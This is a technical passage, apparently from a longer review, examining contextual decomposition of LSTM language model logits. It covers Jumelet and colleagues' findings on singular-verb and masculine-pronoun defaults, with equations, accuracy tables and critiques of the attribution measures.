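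A researcher could also split every product between its two factors instead of choosing an interaction set. The general class in diagNNose, a code library from 2020, does this by calculating Shapley values for the multiplication. When one factor comes from the phrase and the other from elsewhere, each side gets half of the product. Under this rule, the inside part in the example would be 0.505, between the results for ¬INTERCEPT and the original rule.

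### The output gate and the final tanh

The hidden state is $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, so the divided cell state has to pass through one more tanh and one more gate. Murdoch and colleagues factorise the tanh into shares for the two parts and leave the output gate whole:

$$\beta_t^h = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta_t^c)$$

They also tried factorising the output gate, but this did not improve their results. When the gate is left whole and "car" opens it, the full signal released from "boys" counts as a contribution of "boys". Their strict rule for the cell state would exclude this kind of help from another word. The original method thus counts other words' help in releasing a memory but not in keeping it.

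Jumelet and colleagues describe a different step. Their equation divides the output gate and keeps two of its shares:

$$\beta_t^h = o^\beta \odot \beta_t^c + o^b \odot \beta_t^c$$

The formula for the hidden state has no tanh, so read literally it cannot divide the hidden state, because the inside and outside parts would sum to $o_t \odot c_t$ rather than $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. It also has no product with the outside share $o^\gamma$. That omission is awkward because later words can affect when the subject's number reaches the hidden state through the output gate, and capturing this kind of influence was the reason for adding β-γ* to the cell state.

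The worked cell with IN's inside part of 0.78 illustrates the size of the difference. If the output gate has shares of 0.1 from β, 0.5 from γ and 0.2 from the intercept, the gate is 0.8. Since tanh(1.10) is 0.80, the hidden state is 0.64. Factorising the tanh assigns 0.57 of the 0.80 to the phrase.

| Treatment | Inside part | Both parts together |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh factorised, output gate whole (2018) | 0.46 | 0.64 |
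| No tanh, two shares of the output gate (2019, as printed) | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Tanh factorised, two shares of the output gate | 0.17 | 0.64 |

If β-γ* also applied to the output gate, all three of its shares would count, and the result would be 0.46 again.

The diagNNose code suggests that the missing tanh is a shorthand. The library has special rules for a few operations, such as addition and multiplication, and calculates Shapley values for other functions. These include sigmoid and tanh, so a tanh on the cell state is factorised in the same way as the tanh in the candidate. The documentation for diagNNose's *attribute* module lists only one operation that the GCD class changes, multiplication, so the output gate's product follows the same rule as those of the forget and input gates.

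The library is a later rewrite, so this evidence is indirect and cannot prove how the 2019 program calculated its figures. Jumelet explains that earlier implementations depended on a fixed model structure, while the 2020 version wraps the basic operations of PyTorch, a neural network library. Each operation passes on the divided values along with the ordinary ones, whatever the architecture.

### Reading the logits and the cost of a run

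At the last word before the verb, the top layer's hidden state gives

$$z_t = D\beta_t^h + D\gamma_t^h + b_d$$

The first term is the phrase's contribution to each logit. Comparing this term for "greet" and "greets" gives the pruned prediction, which is the form that would score higher if only the inside part counted. Jumelet and colleagues make this comparison both with and without the decoder intercepts $b_d$.

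The difference matters when an interaction set shrinks the inside part. Suppose that under IN a singular subject gives "greets" a lead of 0.9, while the decoder intercepts favour "greet" by 0.5. The pruned prediction is then "greets". If ¬INTERCEPT reduces the lead to a third, as it reduces the inside part in the worked cell, the lead falls to 0.3 and the prediction becomes "greet". The subject still favours the singular, so without the decoder intercepts the prediction would remain "greets".

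Jumelet and colleagues also express a contribution as a fraction of the full logit, $\beta_t^z / z_t$, where $\beta_t^z = D\beta_t^h$. This fraction depends on the logit scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every logit would change every fraction but leave all the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two words' inside scores does not depend on the zero point.

Each phrase needs one modified run of the network, with no backward pass. Singh and colleagues describe the computation for one decomposition as comparable to that of an ordinary forward pass. The main extra work is multiplying β and γ separately by the network's weight matrices. One run gives the phrase's contribution to all 50,000 words in the vocabulary.

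diagNNose makes one run for each word and an initial run with no word in focus, so a sentence of $n$ words takes $n + 1$ runs. The five-word sequence "The boys near the car" takes six runs. Tracing all 15 of its contiguous phrases, from single words to the whole sequence, would take 15.

The library's initial run puts the intercepts in the inside part, which makes it similar to INTERCEPT*. The runs for single words put the intercepts in the outside part with all the other words. This keeps the division to two parts, but the published code cannot calculate ¬INTERCEPT without changes. That set drops the products with intercepts and keeps those with other words, so a program for it must track intercepts and other words separately.

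## Measuring where a verb's number comes from

Jumelet and colleagues applied GCD to three of the sentence sets that Lakretz and colleagues had generated from templates. In the Simple set, the verb directly follows the subject, as in "The boy greets". In NounPP, a phrase such as "near the car" separates them. In NamePP, the phrase contains a name instead of a noun, as in "The boy near Pat greets". Names are singular, so NamePP has only the conditions SS and PS.

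Lakretz and colleagues filled the templates with words drawn at random from small pools: 20 nouns for subjects and objects, 15 verbs, five prepositions, ten names and ten locations. Every singular sentence has a plural version. The Simple set has 600 sentences per condition but at most 300 different tests, because the network predicts the verb before it reads the object, and there are only 20 subjects and 15 verbs.

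For these sentences, Jumelet and colleagues measured each word's share of a verb form's logit, $\beta_t^z / z_t$. They also computed the pruned prediction, which compares the two forms using only the inside part of each logit.

### Reading a decomposition matrix

The shares go into a grid called a decomposition matrix. Each row stands for an input and each column for a word the network might predict. The cell where the row for "boys" meets the column for "greet" holds the share of the logit of "greet" that comes from "boys". A row labelled INIT holds the shares that come from the network's starting states. The last two columns are for the correct and the wrong verb form, which are alternatives for the same position. A reader can see what supported "greet" after "The boys near the car" by reading down its column, which covers the starting states and the five words.

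The cells in a column need not add up to 1, because each row comes from a separate run and no row includes the decoder intercept, which is part of the full logit in the denominator.

Jumelet and colleagues averaged these matrices over the SP sentences and over the PS sentences. In PS sentences, the plural subject contributes most to the score of the correct plural verb. In SP sentences, the singular subject contributes relatively little to the correct verb's score, and much of the score comes from other words. The wrong verbs show the same asymmetry. In an SP sentence, the wrong verb is plural, and its score comes mainly from the plural attractor. In a PS sentence, the wrong verb is singular, and words that have no number, such as "near" and "the", also contribute strongly to its score.

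This was the first evidence for a singular default, but the shares are hard to interpret on their own. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, applied a different attribution method to the same LSTM and found that "the" often gets about as much credit as the noun after it. The evidence for a default is therefore the difference in credit between singular and plural verbs, since credit for a numberless word doesn't show a default by itself.

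Some of the contribution attributed to words without grammatical number may also come from the intercepts. Under IN, when "near" is in focus, the product of two intercepts at that word counts as a contribution of "near". If the matrices use IN, which Jumelet and colleagues present as the direct contribution of a phrase, singular content from the intercepts would appear in the rows of ordinary words. The matrices would then partly repeat the evidence from INTERCEPT*, the set that traces the intercepts and starting states.

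Shares can also mislead about which verb form a word favours, because each contribution is divided by the logit of its own verb form. Suppose "boy" contributes 2.0 to a logit of 10 for "greets" and 1.6 to a logit of 7 for "greet". Its share is 20% for "greets" and 23% for "greet", although it favours "greets" by 0.4. Pruned predictions avoid this problem because they compare the contributions directly.

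### Predictions from part of the logits

The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct verb form scored higher. IN and ¬INTERCEPT both trace the subject, but ¬INTERCEPT leaves out every product that involves an intercept. The figures in brackets come from the same comparison without the decoder intercepts. All the figures use Shapley values averaged over every order of the inputs.

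| Subject | Set and condition | Full model | IN | ¬INTERCEPT | INTERCEPT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Simple S | 100 | 73.3 (91.3) | 69.7 (86.3) | 97.3 (100) |
| Singular | NounPP SS | 99.2 | 93.0 (99.7) | 72.7 (88.7) | 99.8 (99.8) |
| Singular | NounPP SP | 87.2 | 90.3 (99.3) | 60.5 (83.5) | 98.8 (99.8) |
| Singular | NamePP SS | 99.3 | 97.7 (91.3) | 76.2 (90.9) | 99.4 (100) |
| Plural | Simple P | 100 | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 32.7 (7.7) |
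| Plural | NounPP PS | 92.0 | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Plural | NounPP PP | 99.0 | 100 (99.3) | 99.8 (100) | 7.0 (0.5) |
| Plural | NamePP PS | 68.9 | 98.3 (98.2) | 99.9 (99.9) | 1.3 (0.0) |

Jumelet and colleagues reasoned that if the model relied only on the subject, discarding everything else should remove distractions and raise accuracy. With plural subjects, accuracy under IN does rise, from 92.0% to 100% on NounPP PS and from 68.9% to 98.3% on NamePP PS. The model's many errors on sentences like "The boys near Pat greet" therefore come from outside the subject, although this comparison cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the constants.

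With singular subjects, accuracy rises only on SP sentences, where pruning removes the direct contribution of a plural attractor. It falls in the other three singular conditions, most sharply on Simple sentences such as "The boy greets", where it drops from 100% to 73.3%. These sentences have no distracting noun, and the only things outside the subject are the word "The", the starting states and the constants. In more than a quarter of them, the model needs at least one of these to rank the singular verb form above the plural.

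### The constants alone

INTERCEPT* picks the singular form 98% of the time, averaged over the four NounPP conditions. Its accuracy is therefore nearly perfect after singular subjects and close to zero after plural ones, with an average of 51%. According to *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), which includes a similar agreement test, a baseline that ignores the context and always favors the same form would score 50%.

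On Simple sentences, the answer depends more on the subject. INTERCEPT*'s singular and plural accuracies add up to 130%, whereas they would add up to 100% if it always gave the same answer to both versions of a sentence. It must therefore get both versions right in at least 30% of the sentence pairs. This is possible because the words still help set the gates that the constants' content passes through, so a plural subject can weaken or even reverse the singular preference. This effect mostly disappears when a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb. The rest seems to depend on the nearest noun, since INTERCEPT* picks the plural in 7.0% of PP sentences but in none of the PS sentences.

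¬INTERCEPT has the opposite effect. Plural accuracy stays at or near 100%, while singular accuracy falls to between 60.5% and 76.2%. Jumelet and colleagues describe this as a strong preference for plural verbs and take it as confirmation that the singular is a default partly encoded in the intercepts.

"Strong" overstates ¬INTERCEPT's preference for the plural, however. On NounPP, ¬INTERCEPT picks the plural form 67% of the time, although only half of the correct answers are plural. Even after a singular subject, it picks the singular more often than not. INTERCEPT*'s preference for the singular is much stronger.

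### What a singular subject contributes

The decoder intercepts complicate the comparison of singular and plural subjects because they are higher on average for plural verbs. In a pruned prediction, the intercepts can give "greet" a higher score than "greets" even when a singular subject contributes more to "greets".

Without the decoder intercepts, IN gets 99.7% of SS sentences and 99.3% of SP sentences right on NounPP, so the subject alone almost always favours the correct singular form. On Simple sentences, accuracy rises from 73.3% to 91.3%, which recovers about two-thirds of the drop from the full model. The intercepts add a constant bonus to the plural form, and much of the apparent weakness of singular subjects arose because their contribution was smaller than that bonus.

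On NamePP SS, leaving out the decoder intercepts lowers accuracy under IN from 97.7% to 91.3%, although the intercepts favour the plural on average, so removing them should help singular predictions. A few verbs whose singular form has the higher intercept could explain the drop, or the two figures may be swapped in the table. The NounPP comparison holds under either explanation.

The singular figures under IN might still depend partly on the constants, because IN counts several products that involve intercepts as part of the subject's contribution. ¬INTERCEPT removes all of these products, and without the decoder intercepts its accuracy on singular sentences is still between 83.5% and 90.9%. For SP sentences, removing the intercept products lowers accuracy from IN's 99.3% by 15.8 percentage points, and restoring the decoder intercepts lowers it by another 23.0, to the 60.5% in the main column.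 The larger drop comes from a constant that favours the plural, so it is hardly evidence that the network's other constants supply the singular.

Even the smaller loss is ambiguous, because ¬INTERCEPT also removes information about the subject that the forget gate's intercept helped preserve. The amount removed depends on how the Shapley values treat the intercept. When the intercept always comes first in the order, ¬INTERCEPT gets only 7.7% to 14.8% of singular sentences right.

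These results count against the strongest form of the default, in which a singular subject has no effect on the verb's number and the singular comes entirely from the constants. They better fit a weaker form, in which both kinds of subject push the verb towards their own number, plural subjects do so more reliably, and the constants add a push towards the singular. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021), which extends the experiment to Dutch, describes the 2019 finding as a strong bias for singular verbs. That description fits INTERCEPT*, but the full model picks the singular in 49% of NounPP sentences, almost exactly as often as it should.

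A singular subject might also favour "greets" simply because it is a noun. Perhaps any noun raises the score of third-person singular verbs, and only plural nouns carry a mark that reverses the effect. The results would be the same if singular number had the effect, because every subject in these sets is clearly singular or clearly plural. A noun such as "sheep", which has one form for both numbers, could help to separate the two explanations. If "The sheep" favoured "greets" as strongly as "The boy" does, the effect of "boy" would probably come from its being a noun. However, Lakretz and colleagues found a unit that matters only for singular subjects, which makes it more likely that the network does store the singular.

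### How large the push is

Pruned predictions record only which verb form scores higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 5. Singular and plural subjects both have near-perfect scores on NounPP, but this does not show that they contribute equally, and the matrices suggest they do not. For the same reason, the 99.8% for INTERCEPT* on SS sentences does not show that the constants have a large effect on the final prediction.

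The decoder intercepts give the plural a bonus, so adding them is a rough test of how large a lead the singular has. On NounPP SS, the bonus never overturns the lead from INTERCEPT*, and accuracy is 99.8% with or without it. The bonus does overturn the lead from a singular subject under IN in some cases, and accuracy falls from 99.7% to 93.0%. The constants may therefore favour the singular by more than a singular subject does, at least in the closest cases. This test doesn't work for the lead from a plural subject, because the bonus adds to it.

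A more direct measure would be the average difference between the inside scores of "greets" and "greet", for each interaction set and each condition. If the constants gave "greets" a lead of 1 and a singular subject gave it a lead of 0.5, the verb's number would come mostly from the default. If the constants gave it 0.2 and the subject gave it 3, the default would matter only in close cases. Both sets of numbers would produce the same accuracies in the table. These leads need not add up to the model's full preference, but they would show which source contributes more.

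Jumelet and colleagues conclude that there is a strong causal relation between plural subjects and plural verbs, but the word "causal" needs some care. To obtain a pruned prediction, they run the network on the complete sentence and then ignore the outside part of the final logits, so the gates keep the values they had with "near the car" present. The result shows how the method assigns credit within that run, not what the network would predict if "near the car" were missing or if its intercepts were set to zero.

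### The rarer form as the default

Jumelet and colleagues found that the network defaults to the singular, although the plural forms of the verbs in the test sentences were over five times as common as the singular forms in its training text. The decoder intercepts reflect this difference in frequency, but the network's other constants favour the singular, which Jumelet and colleagues call surprising.

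Whether the singular is the rarer class depends on which uses of each verb form were counted. The English plural form is also the infinitive, so "greet" appears in "to greet" and "will greet" as well as in "the boys greet". *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* points out that the same form is also used for the first and second person singular, as in "I greet". Jumelet and colleagues mention no step that separates these uses, and the training text has no grammatical labels, so they probably counted every occurrence of the spelling.

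The ratio of plural to singular forms varies by verb. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) counted both forms of 15 verbs in The Pile, a large text collection used to train language models. They took the verbs from later versions of the Simple and NounPP sets. "Greet" is 13 times as common as "greets", and the ratio ranges from about 2 for "stimulate" to 22 for "understand". "Is" is 2.5 times as common as "are", whose count doesn't include infinitives because the infinitive "be" is a separate form.

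A verb's plural spelling can be more common than its singular spelling even when most of its subjects are singular. In the Wikipedia sample of Linzen and colleagues, 68% of the subjects of present-tense verbs were singular. If the same split held for the verbs in the test, then out of 1,000 verbs that agree with a subject, 680 would have the singular form and 320 the plural. If the plural spelling were five times as common as the singular one overall, it would occur 3,400 times, and only 320 of these, or 9%, would agree with a plural subject. Most of the rest would be infinitives.

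Singular verb spellings could therefore be less common than plural ones overall but more common after a noun phrase that needs a verb, which is the position the test examines. A singular default would then match the frequencies in that position. The count by Jumelet and colleagues rules out a simple link between the default and how often each verb form occurs, but not a link to how often each form occurs after a subject. A researcher could test the second link by parsing the training text and counting the verb forms that follow third-person subjects.

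### A possible role for the gates

The gates may offset the decoder intercepts, which would explain both preferences. A decoder intercept is the same in every context, so a higher value for "greet" improves predictions after "to" or "will" but worsens them after a noun phrase, where singular verbs are more common. The network would then need to favour "greets" there before taking the subject's number into account. The intercepts inside its layers could do this, because they pass through gates that respond to the sentence so far.

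If the decoder intercepts match the overall frequencies exactly, a ratio of 5 to 1 gives "greet" a lead of 1.6, the natural logarithm of 5. For the singular to have 68% of the probability shared by the two forms, "greets" needs a lead of about 0.75. The rest of the network would therefore have to supply a correction of about 2.4 in favour of "greets". A subject's number could then raise or lower the score from this more suitable starting point.

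Some of the results fit this account. On NounPP, INTERCEPT* favours the singular strongly enough to overcome the decoder intercepts in nearly every sentence, while the full model picks the two forms almost equally often. A large singular preference in one part of the network and a plural preference in another would partly cancel out. But the same figures could arise if the two preferences had developed for unrelated reasons. INTERCEPT* also includes the starting states, so the results can't show that the gates' own intercepts are responsible.

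Research on transformers indirectly supports parts of the idea. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) controlled how often each form of certain verbs appeared in the training data of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. When one form's count stayed fixed and its competitor became more common, BERT made more errors on the first form and fewer on the competitor. Frequency thus biased predictions towards the more common form, as the decoder intercepts do in the LSTM.

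Michaelov and Arnett tracked agreement during training in transformers with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs for each size. Early on, the models preferred the more frequent form of each verb, which was "is" rather than "are" but the plural for the other verbs. They then became sensitive to the noun just before the verb, and later improved in all conditions. We would expect this order from the hypothesis, with an early preference for frequent words followed by corrections from context. But the study measured only the models' outputs, so its results do not show which component makes the correction, and transformers have no LSTM gates.

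GCD could test this hypothesis in the original LSTM. Verbs whose plural form has a much higher decoder intercept should show a larger singular lead under INTERCEPT*, because they need a larger correction. "Stimulate" should have a smaller lead than "understand", if their frequencies in Wikipedia differ as they do in The Pile. The verb "be" would be an even better test. If "is" already has the higher decoder intercept, the gates have little or nothing to offset, and the constants should favour "is" much less than they favour "greets". An equally strong preference for "is" would suggest that the default applies to the singular as a category, regardless of word frequency.

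## Measuring where a pronoun's gender comes from

Jumelet and colleagues tested whether the model has a masculine default as well as a singular one. They gave it the opening of a sentence about two people and used GCD to measure how much each word contributed to the logits of "he" and "she".

### A test without a right answer

Both "he" and "she" can follow "The father likes the woman, because". The better choice depends on how the sentence continues, for example "she makes him laugh" or "he enjoys good company". Since neither pronoun is wrong at that point, Jumelet and colleagues could not compute accuracy, so they measured which earlier words support each pronoun.

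Each pronoun in the original WinoBias sentences has a correct referent, but in the relevant template the words that identify it come after the pronoun. The template, from Zhao and colleagues, describes two people interacting, followed by a conjunction, a pronoun and the circumstances, as in "The developer thanked the librarian because she had found the file". Only "had found the file" shows that "she" is the librarian. The systems that Zhao and colleagues tested had the whole sentence, but a language model predicting the pronoun has only the words before it.

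Jumelet and colleagues used these templates for both versions of their test, one with unambiguous words and one with occupations, each with 500 sentences per condition. An MF sentence has a masculine subject and a feminine object. In the occupation version, M and F refer to the stereotypical gender of the occupation. In the labour statistics that Zhao and colleagues report, the share of women averages 25% across the occupations on the male list and 76% across those on the female list. The two lists are about equally one-sided, so a model that had learned these proportions should predict "she" in FF sentences about as readily as "he" in MM sentences.

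### What the full model predicts

The table gives the percentage of sentences in which "he" scored higher than "she". The subject and object columns show pruned predictions, which count only the contribution of the subject or object noun and its determiner. INTERCEPT* traces the network's constants and starting states. The figures in brackets leave out the decoder intercepts.

| Nouns | Condition | Full model | Subject | Object | INTERCEPT* |
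|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | MM | 100 | 100 (93.2) | 100 (97.8) | 100 (93.2) |
| Unambiguous | MF | 58.6 | 100 (86.4) | 47.2 (0.8) | 100 (96.0) |
| Unambiguous | FM | 37.0 | 29.2 (0.6) | 100 (97.2) | 100 (98.0) |
| Unambiguous | FF | 1.2 | 77.2 (0.8) | 88.8 (1.2) | 100 (92.2) |
| Occupations | MM | 100 | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (88.0) |
| Occupations | MF | 94.6 | 100 (99.6) | 95.4 (84.0) | 100 (84.8) |
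| Occupations | FM | 88.8 | 90.6 (77.4) | 100 (100) | 100 (91.0) |
| Occupations | FF | 84.6 | 92.8 (75.6) | 97.4 (84.0) | 100 (89.2) |

With unambiguous words, the full model has no overall preference for "he", which it ranks first in 49% of the sentences. When both people have the same gender, it almost always picks the matching pronoun. When the genders differ, it picks the subject's gender 59% of the time in MF sentences and 63% of the time in FM sentences. The subject is the noun further from the pronoun, so the model is not simply copying the gender of the nearest noun.

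When the nouns are occupations, the model ranks "he" first in 92% of the sentences, and in 84.6% even when both occupations are stereotypically female. The masculine preference therefore appears only when no noun specifies a gender, as a default should.

The figure for FF occupations may combine very different results for different words. The female list runs from "editor" (52% women) to "secretary" (95%), and Jumelet and colleagues report no results for individual occupations. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained three new LSTMs on the same Wikipedia data and measured whether sentences about an occupation were closer to sentences about a man or about a woman. "Nurse" and "receptionist" had a strong female association. A few such words might lead to "she" in the 2019 test while most of the others lead to "he".

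### What each noun contributes

Without the decoder intercepts, unambiguously feminine nouns favour "she" in about 99% of sentences, and unambiguously masculine nouns favour "he" in 86% to 98%.

Adding the decoder intercepts back shows roughly how strong the feminine contributions are. The intercept is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", so a feminine noun's contribution has to favor "she" by more than 1.66 for "she" to score higher. The feminine subject's contribution does this in 71% of FM sentences, and the feminine object's does in 53% of MF sentences. In FF sentences, the figures fall to 23% for the subject and 11% for the object, although the full model ranks "she" first in almost all of them.

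When a sentence has two feminine nouns, neither is usually enough on its own to produce "she", although the complete hidden state favours "she" by a large enough margin. One reason may be that gate factorisation splits the credit between two inputs when either would be nearly enough. The second noun may also overwrite part of what the network stored about the first. In either case, a pruned prediction of "he" for "bride" does not mean that "bride" favours "he".

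The evidence that masculine nouns make their own contribution is weaker. Jumelet and colleagues had no neutral noun to compare with singular and plural subjects, but occupations are close to neutral for gender. Without the decoder intercepts, stereotypically female occupations favour "he" in 76% to 84% of sentences, and stereotypically male ones in nearly 100%. The range for words like "father" and "king" falls between these, so by this count they support "he" no more reliably than stereotypically male occupations do.

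The network may still store masculine gender, but less compactly than feminine gender. Van der Wal and colleagues trained classifiers to tell masculine from feminine words by their embeddings, using 82 word pairs such as "son" and "daughter". The classifiers were right about 93% of the time using the whole embedding and about 90% using a single unit. This unit mainly separated feminine words from all other words, while the remaining units mainly helped identify masculine ones. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this asymmetry to the default found in 2019. But an embedding is only the network's input, so the classifiers do not show how much either kind of information affects the choice between "he" and "she".

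### Three sources of the masculine preference

The decoder intercepts are the easiest source to measure. The intercept for "he" is 1.66 higher than the one for "she", which multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by 5.3. In the training text, "he" was nearly four times as frequent as "she", which corresponds to a difference of just under 1.39.

The two numbers are close enough to suggest that the decoder intercepts reflect word frequency, but networks do not always store word frequency in their intercepts. In *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) found that the output intercepts of their translation transformers hardly changed during training. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023), however, found that a constant in the last part of transformers such as GPT-2 shifts predictions according to word frequency.

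The gate intercepts also favour "he". Without the decoder intercepts, INTERCEPT* still picks "he" in 92% to 98% of sentences with unambiguous nouns and in 85% to 91% of those with occupations. The rate is almost the same for sentences with two men (93.2%) and two women (92.2%), so this preference hardly depends on the gender of the people in the sentence. As in the number test, INTERCEPT* includes the starting states, which may account for part of the preference.

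For verbs, the gates may be correcting the decoder's bias toward the plural, but that explanation works less well for pronouns. "He" has no second use comparable to the infinitive, so its score has no obvious need for correction, yet the gates' constants push in the same direction as the decoder. Either "he" is even more dominant after clauses like the ones in the test, or the constants do more than correct for frequency.

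The remaining source of a pronoun's gender is the occupation words. In sentences with two stereotypically female occupations, each noun favours "he" in most cases before the decoder intercepts are added. The training text may explain this. Zhao and colleagues examined OntoNotes, a collection of annotated texts, and found that over 80% of the entities with a gendered pronoun were male. Mentions of men were also more than twice as likely as mentions of women to contain a job title. If the Wikipedia text used for training has the same pattern, a job title is evidence for "he" even when most people in that job are women.

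It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the words and how much from the gates, because the decomposition may attribute to "nurse" masculine content that comes from the intercepts. The ¬INTERCEPT set would exclude that content, but Jumelet and colleagues report no pronoun results with it.

The paper's appendix shows that the division depends on how the Shapley values treat the intercept. When the intercept always comes first in the order, the feminine subject of an FM sentence favours "he" in 6.2% of cases, compared with 29.2% when all orders count. In FF sentences the figure drops from 77.2% to 50.0%. The overall pattern stays the same, but putting the intercept first moves some of the masculine score from the noun to the intercepts.

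### A difference between two shares

Jumelet and colleagues also calculated a single number for each noun and for the stretches of words between the nouns and before the pronoun:

$$\frac{\beta^z_{he}}{z_{he}} - \frac{\beta^z_{she}}{z_{she}}$$

For each phrase, the researchers subtracted its share of the logit of "she" from its share of the logit of "he". They read a positive value as support for "he" and a negative one as support for "she". In sentences with one man and one woman, both nouns had values that matched their gender, and the feminine values were much larger in magnitude. Stereotypically male occupations had strongly positive values, even higher than those of unambiguous masculine nouns, while stereotypically female occupations did not favour "she". The words in between slightly favoured "he".

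As with the shares for verbs, the measure can have the wrong sign when the two logits differ. For example, a noun that contributes 2 of the 10 in the logit for "he" and 1.8 of the 8 in the logit for "she" favours "he", but the measure is −2.5 percentage points, which indicates "she".

Unequal logits can also make equally strong masculine and feminine nouns score differently. With the same logits of 10 for "he" and 8 for "she", suppose a masculine noun adds 2.5 to "he" and 2 to "she", and a feminine noun adds 2 to "he" and 2.5 to "she". The masculine noun then scores 25% − 25% = 0, and the feminine one 20% − 31.25% = −11.25 points. Jumelet and colleagues attribute the larger feminine values to the higher decoder intercept of "he". But that intercept is not part of any noun's contribution, so it can affect the measure only through the denominator, as in this example.

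The problem probably did not produce the paper's main results. In the sentences with one man and one woman, the full model ranks "he" and "she" first about equally often, so neither logit should be consistently larger. In the sentences with occupations, "he" usually has the higher logit. If the contributions and logits are positive, the higher logit biases the measure towards "she", and the masculine preference appears despite that bias.

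The full model's predictions also support the asymmetry, without relying on shares. The model scores "she" above "he" in 52% of the mixed sentences, although the decoder intercepts favour "he" by 1.66. The hidden state must therefore favour "she" by more than 1.66 in these sentences, even though they contain a masculine noun and the gates' constants also tend to favour "he". This would be unlikely if feminine nouns had no more influence than masculine ones.

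Subtracting the contributions themselves, $\beta^z_{he} - \beta^z_{she}$, would avoid the problem. Jumelet later displayed raw contributions in diagNNose, where they add up to the full logit. Yin and Neubig (2022) make a general case for explaining such differences in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. They adapted three other attribution methods to explain why a model predicts one word instead of another, such as "herself" instead of "himself" after "Katherine can't help". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the adapted methods were generally better than the originals at identifying the word that determines the correct form, here "Katherine".

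### The more frequent pronoun as the default

The model defaults to masculine pronouns, which are more common than feminine ones in the training text, but it also defaults to singular verb forms, which are less common than plural ones. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that a default does not follow directly from training frequency and probably depends on the linguistic phenomenon, though confirming this would require testing a wider range of models.

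The contrast may come from counting infinitives as plural verbs. If singular verbs are more common than plural ones after a subject, both defaults match the more frequent form in the tested position. Checking this for pronouns would require counting "he" and "she" after clauses that mention two people, since the overall ratio of four to one may not hold there.

### Matching gender or finding the referent

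Jumelet and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the model successfully resolves pronouns, meaning that it works out which person a pronoun refers to. In "The father likes the woman, because", "father" supports "he" and "woman" supports "she" at the same time. A network that only added up the genders of the nouns would show the same pattern without linking the pronoun to anyone.

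One way to check where a pronoun's gender comes from is to change the verb. In "Sally frightened Mary because she", English speakers usually take "she" to be Sally, but in "Sally feared Mary because she", they usually take it to be Mary. *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (Davis and van Schijndel, 2020) uses this effect to test 25 LSTMs trained on Wikipedia text. The test sentences combine 246 verbs with noun pairs such as "king" and "queen". If a model's predictions link the pronoun to the likely cause, "she" should be more probable after "The queen frightened the king because" than after "The queen feared the king because".

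The LSTMs preferred masculine pronouns, as in the 2019 result, but the verb made almost no difference. The largest effect was 0.02 bits, a change of about 1.4% in a pronoun's probability, which Davis and van Schijndel dismiss as spurious. GPT-2 XL, a much larger transformer, followed the human pattern. Davis and van Schijndel didn't test the network that Jumelet and colleagues studied, but their LSTMs were similar to it in size and training data, so gender matching is the more likely explanation for the earlier results.

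Another approach is to state the pronoun in advance, so that the test has a right answer. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024) uses contexts such as "The technician thought that he had been having a bad day", after which the model has to use "he" for the technician again. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) traced models' choices on this task to three simultaneous processes: recalling the pronoun tied to the occupation, repeating the most recent pronoun and following stereotypes. The 2019 design cannot separate such processes, because the sentence contains no earlier pronoun to recall or repeat.

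The 2019 test also compares only "he" and "she". After a clause about two people, "they" is a natural continuation, and the model may assign it a higher probability than either. Zhao and colleagues mention that a similar test published at the same time, the Winogender schemas, included gender-neutral pronouns, but *WinoPron* (2024) criticises the analysis of that test for considering only "he" and "she", and for treating different grammatical cases of a pronoun, such as "he" and "him", as equivalent. The preference for "he" over "she" might not hold for "him" and "her", which have their own decoder intercepts.

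All the sentences are in English, and pronoun predictions can differ between languages. *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that verbs like "frightened" and "admired" changed the pronoun preferences of English and Chinese models in the expected direction, but had little or no effect in Spanish and Italian models. The comparison can't be made in Finnish, which uses the same pronoun, "hän", for both "he" and "she".

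## Checking whether the decomposition can be trusted

The results on number and gender depend on how contextual decomposition divides each logit into inside and outside parts. An ordinary run of the network shows whether these parts add up to its actual output. Even if they do, they might give the phrase too much or too little credit, which is harder to check because nobody knows how much of a trained model's preference for "greet" comes from "boys". Researchers have therefore compared the scores with simpler models, removed words from the input, and built tiny networks for which they know the correct credit.

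### Adding up the parts

Saphra and Lopez, in *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, measured how closely the two parts of the logits add up to the true logits in a one-layer LSTM language model with 400 units. They divided the size of the difference between the sum and the true logits by the size of the true logits. The average ratio was below 0.00001, small enough to be rounding error.

This check would catch a program that left out the sigmoid's constant 0.5, or one that followed the 2019 paper's printed equation for the hidden state, which has no tanh. But a program passes automatically if it calculates one part and subtracts it from the total to get the other, as one published version of the 2018 code does in its gates.

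A correct sum also doesn't show that credit is divided correctly between the inputs. Suppose again that a tanh receives 2 from the phrase and 1 from the context, so that its output is 0.995. The shares would add up to 0.995 whether a rule gave half to each input or everything to the phrase. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) defines a family of attribution methods in which the scores of the inputs and the intercepts add up to the logit. Methods in this family can still differ on every score.

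Saphra and Lopez likewise say that their own figure leaves out errors in dividing credit between the words in focus and those words' interactions with others. For example, changing the other words might change the inside part, although their influence should stay mostly in the outside part.

### A measure built on what does not add up

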